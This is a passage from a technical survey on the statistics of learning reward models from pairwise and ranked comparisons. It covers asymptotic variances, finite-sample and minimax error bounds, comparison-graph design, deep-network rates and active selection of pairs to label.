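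A general theorem that Sur and Candès cite guarantees asymptotic normality if d²/n goes to zero. Applied to m items, it would require the number of comparisons per pair to grow without limit. The chess model needs far less data because each comparison involves only two of the parameters. Gao and colleagues also show that the MLE attains the smallest possible constant in the total squared error, which the basic spectral method does not.

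Normality is harder to obtain when some items appear in many more comparisons than others, a case that Han and Xu (2023) allow in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*. A frequently compared item should have a small standard error, but its score is estimated relative to opponents, some of which have few comparisons and large errors. Those errors leave a bias that can be large relative to the item's own standard error. Han and Xu therefore limit how unequal the counts may become, and their simulations suggest that adding comparisons only for the items that already have the most can undermine normality.

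These results are asymptotic, and their conditions are not rules for choosing a sample size. When all items appear about equally often, Han and Xu require the number of comparisons per item to grow faster than (log m)^8, where m is the number of items. For 10,000 items, (log m)^8 is about 50 million. Their own simulations use far smaller datasets, so the condition probably reflects the method of proof more than the estimator's behaviour.

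For language models, the results apply better to leaderboards than to reward models. Among the datasets that Fang and colleagues list, Chatbot Arena has 136,000 comparisons of 53 models, or about 5,100 per model. HH-RLHF, a dataset for training reward models, has 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 responses, so each response appears once on average. A reward model computes every score with one shared function instead of estimating each score separately, so the number of parameters in that function matters again.

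### Dependent labels

Correlated labels contain less information than the formula implies. Suppose the 100 labels came from ten people who each judged the same pair ten times, and any two labels from one person had a correlation of 0.5. The estimate would still centre on the right gap, but its variance would be 5.5 times as large, and the standard error would be 0.53 instead of 0.23. Another usual assumption is that the choice of items to compare is unrelated to their scores, but Fang and colleagues point out that the two may be linked in real comparison networks.

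Pairwise comparisons taken from the same ranking are dependent. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, then A must be above C, so the third comparison is not a separate judgement. InstructGPT's loss does not account for this dependence, because it multiplies the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the pairs in a ranking.

The Plackett–Luce model gives the whole ranking a probability. It treats the labeler as choosing the best of the K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, the chance of choosing response A is

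e^(r_A) / (sum of e^r over the remaining responses),

and the probability of the ranking is the product over the stages. With two responses this is the Bradley–Terry model. With more than two, the chance that A ranks above B is still σ(r_A − r_B), whatever else is in the ranking.

If three responses have equal rewards, each of the six possible rankings has probability 1/6, but multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 1/8. These products sum to 3/4 over the six rankings. The remaining 1/4 is the probability of the two cyclic outcomes, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can produce.

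### Full likelihood or pairs

Splitting rankings into pairs still leads to the true θ if the Plackett–Luce model is correct. Each pair on its own has the correct probability, so the gradient of the pairwise loss still averages zero there. For items with separate scores, Han and Xu show that the pairwise estimator sets the scores so that each item's predicted average rank equals its observed average rank. This makes it a method-of-moments estimator, which does not need the pairs to be independent.

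The dependence does change the variance. For the pairwise loss, the error of the estimate is still roughly the inverse curvature times the gradient. Let H be the expected curvature per ranking and G the covariance matrix of the gradient from one ranking. The limiting variance is then

H⁻¹GH⁻¹,

called the sandwich variance because G sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If the pairs were independent, G would equal H and the expression would reduce to H⁻¹, the ordinary inverse information. Pairs from one ranking share responses, so the off-diagonal covariances between their gradients add to G and not to H.

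Zhu and colleagues derive the asymptotic variances of both estimators for the linear reward model. The full Plackett–Luce maximum-likelihood estimator's variance is the inverse of the Fisher information, and the pairwise estimator has a sandwich variance. By the efficiency theorem, the pairwise estimator's variance can't be smaller than the full estimator's.

The size of the loss is easy to work out when all the responses have equal rewards. With S = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, the pairwise variance divided by the full-likelihood variance is

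4(K + 1)(K − S) / (3K(K − 1)),

whatever the features are.

| Responses ranked (K) | Pairs | Extra variance from splitting | True standard error divided by the one that assumes independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 4% | 1.15 |
| 4 | 6 | 6% | 1.29 |
| 9 | 36 | 14% | 1.83 |

With nine responses per ranking, the most that InstructGPT used, a team that splits each ranking into pairs would need only about 14% more rankings to match the precision of the full likelihood. Reporting standard errors as if the 36 pairs were independent is a more serious mistake, because the true errors are 1.83 times as large. For the pairwise estimator, the 36 pairs give about as much information as 11 independent comparisons. Other reward values would change these figures, but splitting can't make the asymptotic variance lower than it is under the full likelihood.

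Zhu and colleagues compared the two estimators in a small simulation. They drew three-dimensional features and a true θ from normal distributions, used rankings of four and of nine responses, and varied the number of rankings from 10 to 500. Both estimators converged as the samples grew. The full likelihood had a smaller error, and the difference was wider with nine responses than with four. The simulated labels followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly, so the experiment doesn't show how the estimators perform on human rankings that deviate from it.

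Standard errors for the full likelihood can take a lot of computation. Han and Xu compute the expected information by summing over possible orders of each ranking, and a ranking of K items has K! orders. That is 362,880 for nine responses and about 87 billion for the fourteen horses in some of the races they analyse, where they did not use the full likelihood. Fitting the model does not require this sum. In the linear model with a fixed number of features, an analyst can also avoid it for the standard errors by averaging the curvature of the loss over the observed rankings.

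The finite-sample bounds in Zhu and colleagues favor the pairwise estimator by a wide margin, although its large-sample variance is never smaller than that of the full-likelihood estimator. The error bound for the full-likelihood estimator has a worse constant for large reward gaps and contains a factor of K², which is 81 for nine responses and is absent from the pairwise bound. Zhu and colleagues think the K² factor probably comes from a "loose analysis" of the full likelihood.

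## Error with finitely many comparisons, and the minimax lower bound

Large-sample theory gives the right constant but not the number of comparisons needed for the theory to be accurate. A finite-sample bound holds at every n with a stated probability, but usually has a worse constant. For linear rewards, the standard bound is a lemma by Zhu and colleagues that extends an earlier result about ranking items to arbitrary features.

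### The bound

Let θ be the true parameter vector, Δ the estimate minus θ, and V the average of zzᵀ over the n comparisons. The lemma measures the error in a norm weighted by V:

‖Δ‖_V = √(ΔᵀVΔ) = √(average of (Δ·z)² over the comparisons).

Since Δ·z is the error in one pair's reward gap, this is the root-mean-square error in the gaps of the pairs that people compared. With probability at least 1 − δ,

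‖Δ‖_V ≤ Cκ√((d + log(1/δ))/n).

Here C is a fixed number. The curvature constant κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R) is the largest value of 1/σ′(gap) when no gap exceeds the reward range R. If the features have length at most L and θ has length at most B, then R = 2LB. (The published statement has LB in the exponents, but the proof uses 2LB.)

In high dimensions, requiring more confidence barely increases the error bound, because log(1/δ) is added to d. Lowering the chance of failure from 1% to one in a million raises log(1/δ) from 4.6 to 13.8, a small change when d is 4,000.

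### The proof

Write ℓ for the average log loss and g for its gradient at θ. The MLE minimises ℓ over a bounded set that contains θ, so its loss is no higher than the truth's:

ℓ(θ + Δ) ≤ ℓ(θ).

Next comes the curvature. The Hessian of ℓ is the average of σ′(gap)zzᵀ, and σ′ is at least 1/κ for every gap that the set allows. The loss therefore rises above its tangent at θ by at least a quadratic amount:

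ℓ(θ + Δ) ≥ ℓ(θ) + g·Δ + ‖Δ‖_V²/(2κ).

Together the two inequalities give ‖Δ‖_V²/(2κ) ≤ −g·Δ. The estimate can stray from the truth only as far as the slope of the loss at the truth pulls it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, −g·Δ is at most √(gᵀV⁻¹g) times ‖Δ‖_V, and dividing by ‖Δ‖_V leaves

‖Δ‖_V ≤ 2κ√(gᵀV⁻¹g).

What remains is the size of g, the average of (p − y)z, where p is the true win probability and y the label. Its mean is zero. The labels are independent, so the cross terms vanish on average, and no label has a variance above 1/4. Hence

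average of gᵀV⁻¹g ≤ (1/4n²) Σ zᵢᵀV⁻¹zᵢ = d/(4n).

The last step holds because the sum is the trace of V⁻¹Σzᵢzᵢᵀ. This matrix is n times the d-dimensional identity, so its trace is nd. The noise therefore has typical size ½√(d/n), and the root-mean-square error is at most κ√(d/n). Zhu and colleagues get the version with δ by applying a concentration inequality for quadratic forms in bounded independent variables.

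The argument still holds if training stops before reaching the minimum loss, but the bound grows by at most √(2κε), where ε is the gap between the final average loss and the minimum. This increase can be large even when ε is small. With a reward range of 2, κ is about 9.5, so stopping 0.01 above the minimum can add as much as 0.44 to the bound.

When all the pairs are evenly matched and R is close to 0, κ is 4 and the bound is 4√(d/n), twice the 2√(d/n) that the large-sample formula gives. This is the most favourable case. The gap is much larger elsewhere, because the proof treats every comparison as if it were as uninformative as the assumptions allow.

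For a reward head with 4,000 features, 80,000 comparisons and a reward range of 2, the bound is about 2.1, which is worse than the error of at most 2 guaranteed by setting every gap to zero without looking at the data. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take 36 million comparisons, whereas the large-sample formula for evenly matched pairs gives 1.6 million. The lemma is therefore a poor guide to how much data a team should buy, though it is useful for showing how the error scales.

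### Directions that nobody compared

The weighted norm does not measure error in a direction along which the compared responses never differ. Suppose one feature records whether a response contains code, and in every comparison in the dataset either both responses contain code or neither does. The difference in that feature is then always zero, so the feature's estimated weight could be wrong by any amount without changing ‖Δ‖_V. Yet the policy may later have to choose between a response with code and one without.

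Directions in which few comparisons differ cause a milder form of the same problem. If 1% of the comparisons differ only in the code feature, a weighted error of 0.1 allows an error of 1 in that feature's weight. In general, dividing the weighted bound by the square root of V's smallest eigenvalue gives a bound on the ordinary length of Δ.

When V has no inverse, Zhu and colleagues replace it with V + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number, and add λB² inside the square root. Choosing λ of order κ²(d + log(1/δ))/(B²n) keeps the same rate. For a direction that no comparison covers, however, the bound only limits the error to a multiple of B, which already follows from the assumption that θ has length at most B.

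### Why no estimator can do much better

An upper bound of order √(d/n) does not rule out a method with smaller error. To settle this, the minimax approach fixes a class of problems, here all parameter vectors in the bounded set, and scores each estimator by its error on the hardest problem in the class. An estimator is minimax optimal if its worst-case error is within a constant factor of the lowest that any estimator can achieve. Unlike asymptotic efficiency, this criterion covers finite n and biased and irregular estimators, but it does not determine the constant factor in the error.

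These lower bounds hold because similar parameters are hard to tell apart. For example, if the reward gap between A and B is either 0 or 0.1, A wins 50% or 52.5% of the time. Over 100 comparisons, A's expected number of wins differs by 2.5 between the two cases, but the standard deviation is 5, so the best possible guess at which gap is true is wrong about 40% of the time. An estimator that was always accurate to within 0.05 would always identify the true gap, so no such estimator exists.

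With d parameters, there are far more candidates that the data might not distinguish. In coordinates where ‖·‖_V is ordinary length, each candidate differs from a central vector by plus or minus √(0.05/n) in every coordinate. By a standard result in coding theory, we can choose at least 2^(d/8) of these candidates so that any two differ in at least d/8 coordinates. The squared distance between any two is then between 0.025d/n and 0.2d/n.

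The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two candidates, which is the expected log-likelihood ratio, measures how well n labels can distinguish them. For the Bradley–Terry model it is at most n/8 times their squared distance, which here is 0.025d. Identifying one candidate out of 2^(d/8) takes about log(2^(d/8)) = 0.087d units of information. Because the divergence is smaller than this, Fano's inequality implies that every method picks the wrong candidate more than half the time when d is large. If an estimator's error were always below half the spacing between candidates, the candidate nearest its estimate would always be the right one. No estimator can achieve this, so the worst-case squared error is at least a constant times d/n.

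Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, used this approach to prove matching bounds for items that each have their own score, closing a gap that earlier work had left between the proven rate of the MLE and the lower bound. The worst-case squared error of the MLE in the weighted norm is of order d/n, and no estimator has a better order. This result requires enough comparisons for the packing of candidates to fit inside the bounded set. The main technical difficulty was building that packing in the weighted norm. Zhu and colleagues state, without writing out the proof, that a similar argument works for general features, and the sketch above does not require the features to be item labels.

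### What "optimal" covers

The theorem describes how the error depends on d and n when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the pairs are fixed in advance and the reward range is a constant. Treating the range as constant hides a factor of order κ³ between the upper and lower bounds, since the proof above gives an upper bound of κ²d/n on the squared error and the lower bound of Shah and colleagues is proportional to d/(κn). The rate in d and n does not determine how much of this factor comes from the difficulty of the problem and how much from the proofs.

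Shah and colleagues prove that the minimax error is infinite if the rewards can be arbitrarily large, so some limit on them is unavoidable. For any number of labels, some gaps are so wide that the favourite almost certainly wins every comparison, and then we cannot tell from the labels whether the gap is even wider.

A rate-optimal estimator can also be easy to improve, because minimax rates don't reflect constant factors. In the setting that Sur and Candès simulated, shrinking the estimates cuts the mean squared error by a factor of about three. Rate optimality is not unique to maximum likelihood either, since any estimator whose error is within a constant factor of the MLE's has the same rate.

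Shah and colleagues also found that the error rate depends on d and n in the same way whatever the form of the question. Asking people to pick the best of several items, or to give numerical scores, changes only the constants.

### How the comparison graph sets the rate

If every item has its own score, V is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, with each edge weighted by the share of comparisons its pair received. The MLE's rate in the weighted norm is the same for every connected graph. But someone who wants the scores of all the items usually cares about the unweighted sum of squared errors, which depends heavily on the graph.

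With d items and n comparisons, an item appears in 2n/d comparisons on average, so the squared error in its score is of order d/n at best, and the total over d items is of order d²/n. Whether a design achieves this depends on λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. (The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the comparison probabilities.) Shah and colleagues prove that the MLE's total squared error is at most a constant times d/(λ₂n). This bound is larger when the comparison graph has a bottleneck, because λ₂ is then small.

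When people compare each item only with the next one in a chain, the estimated gap between the two ends is the sum of the d − 1 estimated gaps between neighbours, so their errors add up. In a complete graph, where people compare every pair equally often, each pair has its own direct comparisons and is also linked by many short paths through other items.

The table applies the large-sample formula to 50 equally good items and 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over the pairs in each design. A star compares one central item with each of the others. A barbell is two complete graphs of 25 items each, linked by a single pair.

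| Design | Distinct pairs | Standard error, best-measured gap | Standard error, worst-measured gap | Proven worst-case rate for total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 1,225 | 0.14 | 0.14 | d²/n |
| Star | 49 | 0.14 | 0.20 | d²/n |
| Barbell | 601 | 0.14 | 0.53 | between d³/n and d⁴/n |
| Chain | 49 | 0.14 | 0.98 | between d³/n and d⁴/n |

The root-mean-square error over the compared pairs is 0.14 in all four designs, so they perform equally well in the weighted norm. But the chain's estimate of the gap between its end items is seven times less precise than the complete graph's. The star has no more distinct pairs than the chain, but it does almost as well as the complete graph because any two of its items are at most two steps apart. Expander graphs, in which each item has only a few opponents but no group of items is poorly connected to the rest, also achieve the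 d²/n rate. Shah and colleagues prefer them for small samples because a complete graph needs at least d(d − 1)/2 comparisons to include every pair once.

For the chain, the proven upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of d. Under the large-sample formula, its total squared error is (d + 1)/3 times that of the complete graph, or 17 times for 50 items, so it grows like d³/n. Shah and colleagues conjecture that this slower growth holds in general, and they prove it when people report noisy numerical differences instead of choices. In their simulations, which used the Thurstone model and averaged 40 trials per setting, the complete and star graphs had the smallest errors and the chain and barbell had the largest.

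Suppose a team samples responses from two versions of a model and nearly always compares responses from the same version, so the comparison graph resembles a barbell. The labels may be enough to rank each version's responses accurately and still give little information about which version is better. A linear reward model can use shared features to compare the versions, but only if the features that separate them also vary among responses from the same version.

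### Richer classes of reward functions

A linear reward in d fixed features is a strong assumption. The likelihood argument also works for other classes of reward functions, and it is simplest when the class has a finite number M of candidates, including the true reward function.

Let p be the true probability that the first response in a pair wins and q the probability under a wrong candidate. The MLE can select that candidate only if its likelihood is at least as high as the truth's. The expected square root of the likelihood ratio is a product over the comparisons of

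√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) ≤ 1 − (p − q)²/2.

The whole product is therefore at most e^(−ns/2), where s is the average of (p − q)² over the compared pairs. By Markov's inequality, this also limits the probability that the wrong candidate beats the truth. Adding up these probabilities over all M candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the MLE satisfies

average of (p − q)² ≤ 2 log(M/δ)/n.

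With a million candidates, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.01, the typical error in the predicted probability is at most six percentage points. The proof uses neither linearity nor convexity. The factor κ enters only when the bound on probabilities is converted to a bound on reward gaps, because an error in p can correspond to a gap error up to κ times as large.

Most useful classes are infinite. For these, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues use bracketing numbers in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). An ε-bracket is a pair of functions, one below the other and at most ε apart, and the bracketing number is the number of brackets needed to enclose every preference probability that the class can produce. When ε is 1/n, moving within a bracket has little effect on the likelihood of n labels, so the bracketing number can replace M. *LEASE* (2024), a paper on learning from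 few preferences, uses a bound of this form on the summed squared error of the predicted probabilities.

The closely related covering number is the smallest number of functions needed to have one within ε of every member of the class. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) notes that it never exceeds the bracketing number at width 2ε. Zhan and colleagues state that the two are of the same order in this setting because a label has only two possible values.

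For linear rewards, the logarithm of either number is about d log(1/ε), since a grid of spacing ε in d dimensions has roughly (1/ε)^d points. The general bound therefore matches the linear one up to a factor of log n. Zhan and colleagues use the general bound to prove a policy guarantee, which also depends on κ and on how well the data cover the policy's choices.

The results in this section assume that the class contains the true reward (realizability). A larger class makes this assumption more plausible but also raises the covering number.

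When Zhu and colleagues extended their lemma to nonlinear rewards, the bound gained a term proportional to how sharply the reward function curves in its parameters. This term doesn't shrink as n grows, and they leave its removal as an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that they bound the error in the parameters, and a neural network can produce identical rewards from different parameters (for example, after swapping two hidden units). Bounds on the predicted probabilities avoid this ambiguity.

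### Deep networks and smooth rewards

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) replaces the assumption that the network can represent the true reward exactly with the assumption that the reward is smooth in its inputs. In this subsection, d is the number of inputs to the network and β measures smoothness. Roughly, β = 1 means that the reward has a bounded slope, and β = 2 means that its slope also changes at a bounded rate. The network is fully connected with rectified linear units, and the estimator is the exact maximiser of the likelihood over all networks of a given width and depth.

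The size of the network involves a trade-off. Let m be a size parameter that grows with the depth. A larger network can imitate the true reward more closely, and the loss from imperfect imitation falls like m^(−2β/d). A larger network also fits more noise, and that part of the error grows like m/√n. The two are equal when m = n^(d/(2d + 4β)), which gives, up to logarithmic factors,

squared error in the reward ≤ constant × n^(−β/(d + 2β)).

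With ten inputs and β = 1, the exponent is 1/12, so halving the bound takes 4,096 times as much data. With β = 2, it takes 128 times as much. Even for an extremely smooth reward, the squared error bound falls only about as fast as 1/√n, while for a linear model it falls as 1/n. Luo and colleagues prove no matching lower bound, and the slow rate is probably due in part to their method of proof. In ordinary regression, the best possible exponent for a β-smooth function is 2β/(d + 2β), which is twice as large.

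The theorem also requires a fixed, finite set of responses that recur across prompts, with a comparison graph whose λ₂ stays above a positive constant. These conditions fit a recommender choosing among 20 products better than they fit a language model that generates a new response each time.

Luo and colleagues then ask how the error in the reward affects the policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted reward. Such a policy suffers most from near-ties, where a small error can reverse the order. Their margin condition limits how common near-ties are. For any t below 1/2, the share of prompts on which the best response beats a given rival with probability at most 1/2 + t must not exceed

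constant × t^(α/(1 − α)).

The parameter α lies between 0 and 1. A value near 0 imposes almost no restriction, and a value near 1 means that hardly any prompt has nearly tied best responses. Under this condition, they prove that the expected loss of reward is at most a constant times the squared error raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α). The power rises from 1/3 to 1 as α goes from 0 to 1, and a higher power gives a smaller bound when the error is small.

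A short argument gives a better bound. If the policy picks the wrong response, the true reward it loses is at most the sum of the errors in the two fitted rewards. This gives a power of 1/2 without any margin condition. To use the margin condition, we split the mistakes by whether they lose more or less reward than some threshold. Mistakes below the threshold are rare by the margin condition, and those above it require a large error in the fitted reward. Choosing the threshold to balance the two parts gives a power of 1/(2 − α), which exceeds 1/(3 − 2α) for every α below 1. The bound still supports the qualitative claim that clear preferences reduce the loss from a given reward error.

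Preferences over text are probably not clear in this sense. Almost any good answer has a paraphrase that is nearly as good, so the best response to an open-ended prompt is usually only slightly better than the next best. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, although Luo and colleagues cite its data as an example of high consensus.

Their simulations used ten inputs, two possible responses, a sinusoidal reward and 16,384 training comparisons. The policy's loss fell as the networks grew and then rose again, with a broad range of sizes close to the best. In a second experiment, they replaced the preference probabilities of 10% to 80% of the comparisons with values between 0.4 and 0.6, and the loss increased with the share of ambiguous labels. The network in that experiment had a depth of 4 and a width of 64, whereas the theorem prescribes about 43,000 layers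 and a width of 45,600 for β = 1 and the same amount of data. The experiments support a general trade-off but provide little evidence about the theorem's rate or its prescribed architecture.

### What the rates mean for a pretrained language model

The smoothness rate greatly overstates how much data reward modelling needs in practice. If the input is a vector of 4,000 numbers and β = 1, halving the bound would multiply the data requirement by a number with more than 1,200 digits. Developers get useful reward models from tens of thousands of comparisons, so the class of all smooth functions must be far larger than the problem requires. The rate applies to a network that starts with no knowledge of language and must be able to learn any smooth reward function.

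Counting parameters also gives no meaningful bound, because the log covering number of a network is typically at least proportional to its number of weights, and Skywork-Reward's larger model has more than 300,000 weights per comparison. A meaningful bound would have to count only the reward functions that fine-tuning can reach from the pretrained weights in one pass over the data. That set may be small, but none of these theorems bounds its size.

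The linear theory gives a more hopeful account of pretraining when the network stays frozen. With V + λI in place of V, the same noise calculation replaces d with the effective dimension

Σ s/(s + λ),

where s runs over the eigenvalues of V. A direction in which the compared responses vary a lot counts as nearly 1, and a direction in which they barely vary counts as nearly 0. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful text usually lie close to a low-dimensional surface. If 4,000 features had an effective dimension of 100, the earlier bound of 2.1 would drop to about 0.34, plus a term for the directions that λ suppresses. This still assumes that the true reward is linear in the features, and pretraining on next-word prediction does not guarantee that.

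*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph by Chen, Chi and colleagues, describes a similar limit in the wider field, where sharp and complete finite-sample results exist only in relatively basic settings. The monograph concentrates on problems with finitely many states and actions.

For a particular reward model, a held-out test is more informative than any of these rates. An accuracy of 70% on 2,000 fresh comparisons has a standard error of about one percentage point, regardless of the network's size or training. But the result applies only to pairs like those in the test set. If the test set has no pairs that compare code with prose, a high accuracy doesn't show that the model ranks such pairs correctly.

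## How much one comparison tells: reward range, choice of pairs and richer labels

A predictable label adds little to the estimate of a reward gap. The information in one comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that response A wins. It is 0.25 when the responses are evenly matched, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. Beyond that, it falls by a factor of almost e for each extra unit of gap.

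Once one response's reward is far above the other's, widening the gap barely changes the win rate. The better response wins about 98 of 100 comparisons at a gap of 4 and about 99 at a gap of 5. Ten wins out of ten would have a chance of only 1 in 1,024 if the responses were equal, so such a lopsided result shows which response is better, but it doesn't show how much better.

| Reward gap (R) | Favourite's chance of winning | Information per comparison | κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R) | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
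|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 | 400 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 9.5 | 950 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 57 | 5,700 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 405 | 41,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 2.2 million |

The curvature constant κ depends on the assumed reward range, not on the pairs in the dataset. The lemma of Zhu and colleagues misprints the exponent in κ as LB instead of R = 2LB. Their theorem on rankings split into pairs has 2LB, as does *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025). With a feature bound L of 1 and a parameter bound B of 5, κ is 150 if the exponent is LB and 22,000 if it is 2LB.

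Some pairs in preference data have large reward gaps. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. Of about 17,300 pairs grouped by reward difference, 43% fell between −1 and 1, 38% between 1 and 3, and 19% above 3. If those scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, a comparison from the last group gives less than a fifth as much information as one between evenly matched responses.

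### Where the exponential factor comes from

The finite-sample proof in the previous section bounds the typical error in the compared gaps by κ√(d/n), which grows like e^R. The e^R factor might arise because the problem is hard, the estimator is poor or the proof is loose.

If every pair in the dataset has a gap of exactly R, the large-sample formula gives a root-mean-square error of √(κd/n). No regular estimator can do better, so replacing maximum likelihood with another one would not remove the factor of √κ for such data.

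The remaining factor of √κ comes from the proof, which combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. It uses the lowest curvature of the loss, 1/κ, which occurs only at a reward gap of R, and the highest variance of the label, 1/4, which occurs only at a gap of 0. But the variance of a label equals the expected curvature of its loss, so comparisons that give little curvature also add little noise. At R = 10, combining the two worst cases alone inflates the bound by a factor of 148.

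The bound overstates the error even more when most pairs are close in reward. If every pair were evenly matched but the assumptions allowed reward gaps of up to 10, the large-sample error would be 2√(d/n) and the bound would be 22,000√(d/n).

### Weighting the error by local curvature

A better bound measures the error with the information that each comparison actually carries. Let M be the total information, Σ p(1 − p)zzᵀ, as before. The squared error in the norm weighted by M is

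‖Δ‖_M² = Σ p(1 − p)(Δ·z)²,

where Δ is again the estimate minus the truth. An error in a lopsided pair's gap counts for little in this sum, because it barely changes the predicted probability. M is the Hessian of the loss at the true θ, so researchers call this a local norm.

The proof for the MLE is short when the pairs are fixed in advance. Let s = Σ (y − p)z be the total noise. Its covariance is exactly M, so the average of sᵀM⁻¹s is d, with no κ. Because the MLE minimises a convex loss over a convex set that contains θ,

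Σ (σ(θ̂·z) − σ(θ·z))(Δ·z) ≤ Δ·s,

where θ̂ is the estimate. Each bracketed difference on the left equals Δ·z times the average slope of σ between the true gap and the fitted one.

What remains is to compare that average slope with the slope at the truth. The sigmoid has a property called self-concordance: the absolute value of σ″ never exceeds σ′, so σ′ can change by at most a factor of e when the gap changes by 1. It follows that the average slope is at least p(1 − p)/(1 + |Δ·z|). Both gaps lie between −R and R, so |Δ·z| is at most 2R. The left side is therefore at least ‖Δ‖_M²/(1 + 2R), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

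‖Δ‖_M ≤ (1 + 2R)√(sᵀM⁻¹s).

The right side is typically about (1 + 2R)√d. An exponential factor returns only if we convert this into an unweighted error. Since p(1 − p) is at least 1/κ, the root-mean-square error in the compared gaps is at most about (1 + 2R)√(κd/n). At R = 10 this is seven times smaller than the old bound. Below a range of about 4.6 it is slightly larger, because the added factor 1 + 2R is then larger than the factor √κ that the new proof removes. In large samples Δ·z shrinks towards zero, so 1 + |Δ·z| approaches 1, which recovers the classical error.

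This approach comes from work on logistic bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and observes a yes-or-no outcome. Das and colleagues extend a bound for the constrained MLE from that literature and credit Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2021) with similar guarantees. With features of length at most 1 and θ of length at most S, their error in the local norm is at most of order

S^(3/2) √(d log(St/d) + log(t/δ))

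after about t comparisons. The extra logarithms allow the team to choose each pair in the light of earlier labels.

Li and colleagues prove a local bound for an estimator that updates on each comparison once. Converted to a bound on the total unweighted error, it is of order √(κd). They compare this with a published bound of order κ√d for the MLE and conclude that their estimator is statistically more efficient. But the MLE also has a local bound without κ, so the factor of √κ is a difference between two bounds and does not show that either estimator is more accurate.

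In logistic bandits, κ can disappear from the leading term because researchers measure losses in win probability, whereas in RLHF theory they measure them in reward. At a gap of 6, an error of 0.001 in the win probability corresponds to an error of about 0.4 in the gap, compared with 0.004 for evenly matched responses. Das et al. and Li et al. both argue for this reason that √κ has to stay in their bounds, though neither group proves a matching lower bound. Their argument is convincing if a team can compare only lopsided pairs, but not necessarily if it can choose closer ones.

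### Asking about the most uncertain pair

Teams training reward models can usually choose which prompts and responses to send to labelers. A natural rule is to pick the pair whose reward gap the current data determine least well. Zhu and colleagues suggest picking the pair whose feature difference z is largest in the norm weighted by (V + λI)⁻¹, where V is the average of zzᵀ over past comparisons. This favours feature differences that the dataset covers poorly.

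Das and colleagues build an algorithm called APO on a refinement of this rule. It weights each past comparison by its fitted curvature, so a foregone result from an earlier round hardly counts as coverage. In each round the algorithm computes

uncertainty = √(zᵀ(M̂ + λI)⁻¹z)

for every prompt and pair of responses, where M̂ is the total information at the current estimate. Apart from the λ term, this is the estimated standard error of the gap. The algorithm requests a label for the pair with the highest value and refits the MLE. At the end it averages the estimates from all rounds and picks the response with the highest average reward.

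Their theorem bounds the reward lost on the worst prompt by an amount of order d√(κ/T) after T labels, ignoring logarithms and powers of S. The proof relies on the algorithm always selecting the most uncertain pair, so that no other pair can be more uncertain than the chosen one. Each label reduces uncertainty in the direction it tests, and because there are only d directions, the total uncertainty over all rounds is limited. The average uncertainty over T rounds is therefore at most of order √(κd/T), and multiplying by the local error of about √d gives the bound.

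Das and colleagues also construct a case in which choosing prompts uniformly at random fails. There are N prompts with two responses each, and response A is better on every prompt. On N − 1 prompts z is (1, 0), and on the remaining one it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true parameter is θ = α(1/2, √3/2), so the gap is α/2 on every prompt. They set α = 2 log(N − 1), so that A wins with probability 1 − 1/N.

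A team that labels T randomly chosen prompts, with T far below N, will probably miss the unusual one and see A win every time. The likelihood then increases with the first coordinate of the estimate, so the MLE restricted to length α is (α, 0). This estimate gives the unusual prompt a gap of −α/2, so the policy picks B there and loses α/2. This happens with probability at least 1 − 2T/N. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the probability is at least 98% and the loss is 9.2.

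Two comparisons can be enough if the team chooses them by uncertainty. After a label on an ordinary prompt, the unusual prompt has the higher uncertainty because part of its z points in an untested direction. If A wins both comparisons, the likelihood is symmetric in the two feature differences, so the restricted MLE points halfway between them, which is exactly the direction of θ.

The example depends on judging a policy by its worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than 0.001. The example also depends on having far fewer labels than prompts, and Das and colleagues note that the problem becomes trivial once the team can label every prompt. Li and colleagues cite the example as evidence that the loss may not fall as samples increase, which is a stronger claim than it supports.

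APO's rule is flawed because it accounts for how uncertain a gap is but not for how predictable the next label will be. The value of a new label depends on p(1 − p) times the squared standard error. A pair with a predicted gap of 6 and a standard error of 2 scores 0.01 on this measure, while an evenly matched pair with a standard error of 0.5 scores 0.06. APO would still choose the first pair because its standard error is larger.

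Das and colleagues tested a simpler version that selects pairs for labelling in batches and uses V in place of M̂. In one experiment, a sentiment classifier labelled pairs of film-review continuations written by GPT-2. The reward model predicted held-out preferences better with 5% of the training pairs chosen by APO than with 40% chosen at random. After reinforcement learning, the policy trained on APO's reward model won 60% of comparisons against the policy from the random baseline. APO also won 60 to 40 on Anthropic's dialogue data with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

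Other models, not people, supplied the preferences in both experiments. For the dialogue data, the team built the training set so that the choice of pairs would matter, with 4,500 close pairs, 2,500 intermediate pairs and 1,000 lopsided ones. Random selection from a different mixture might do better or worse.

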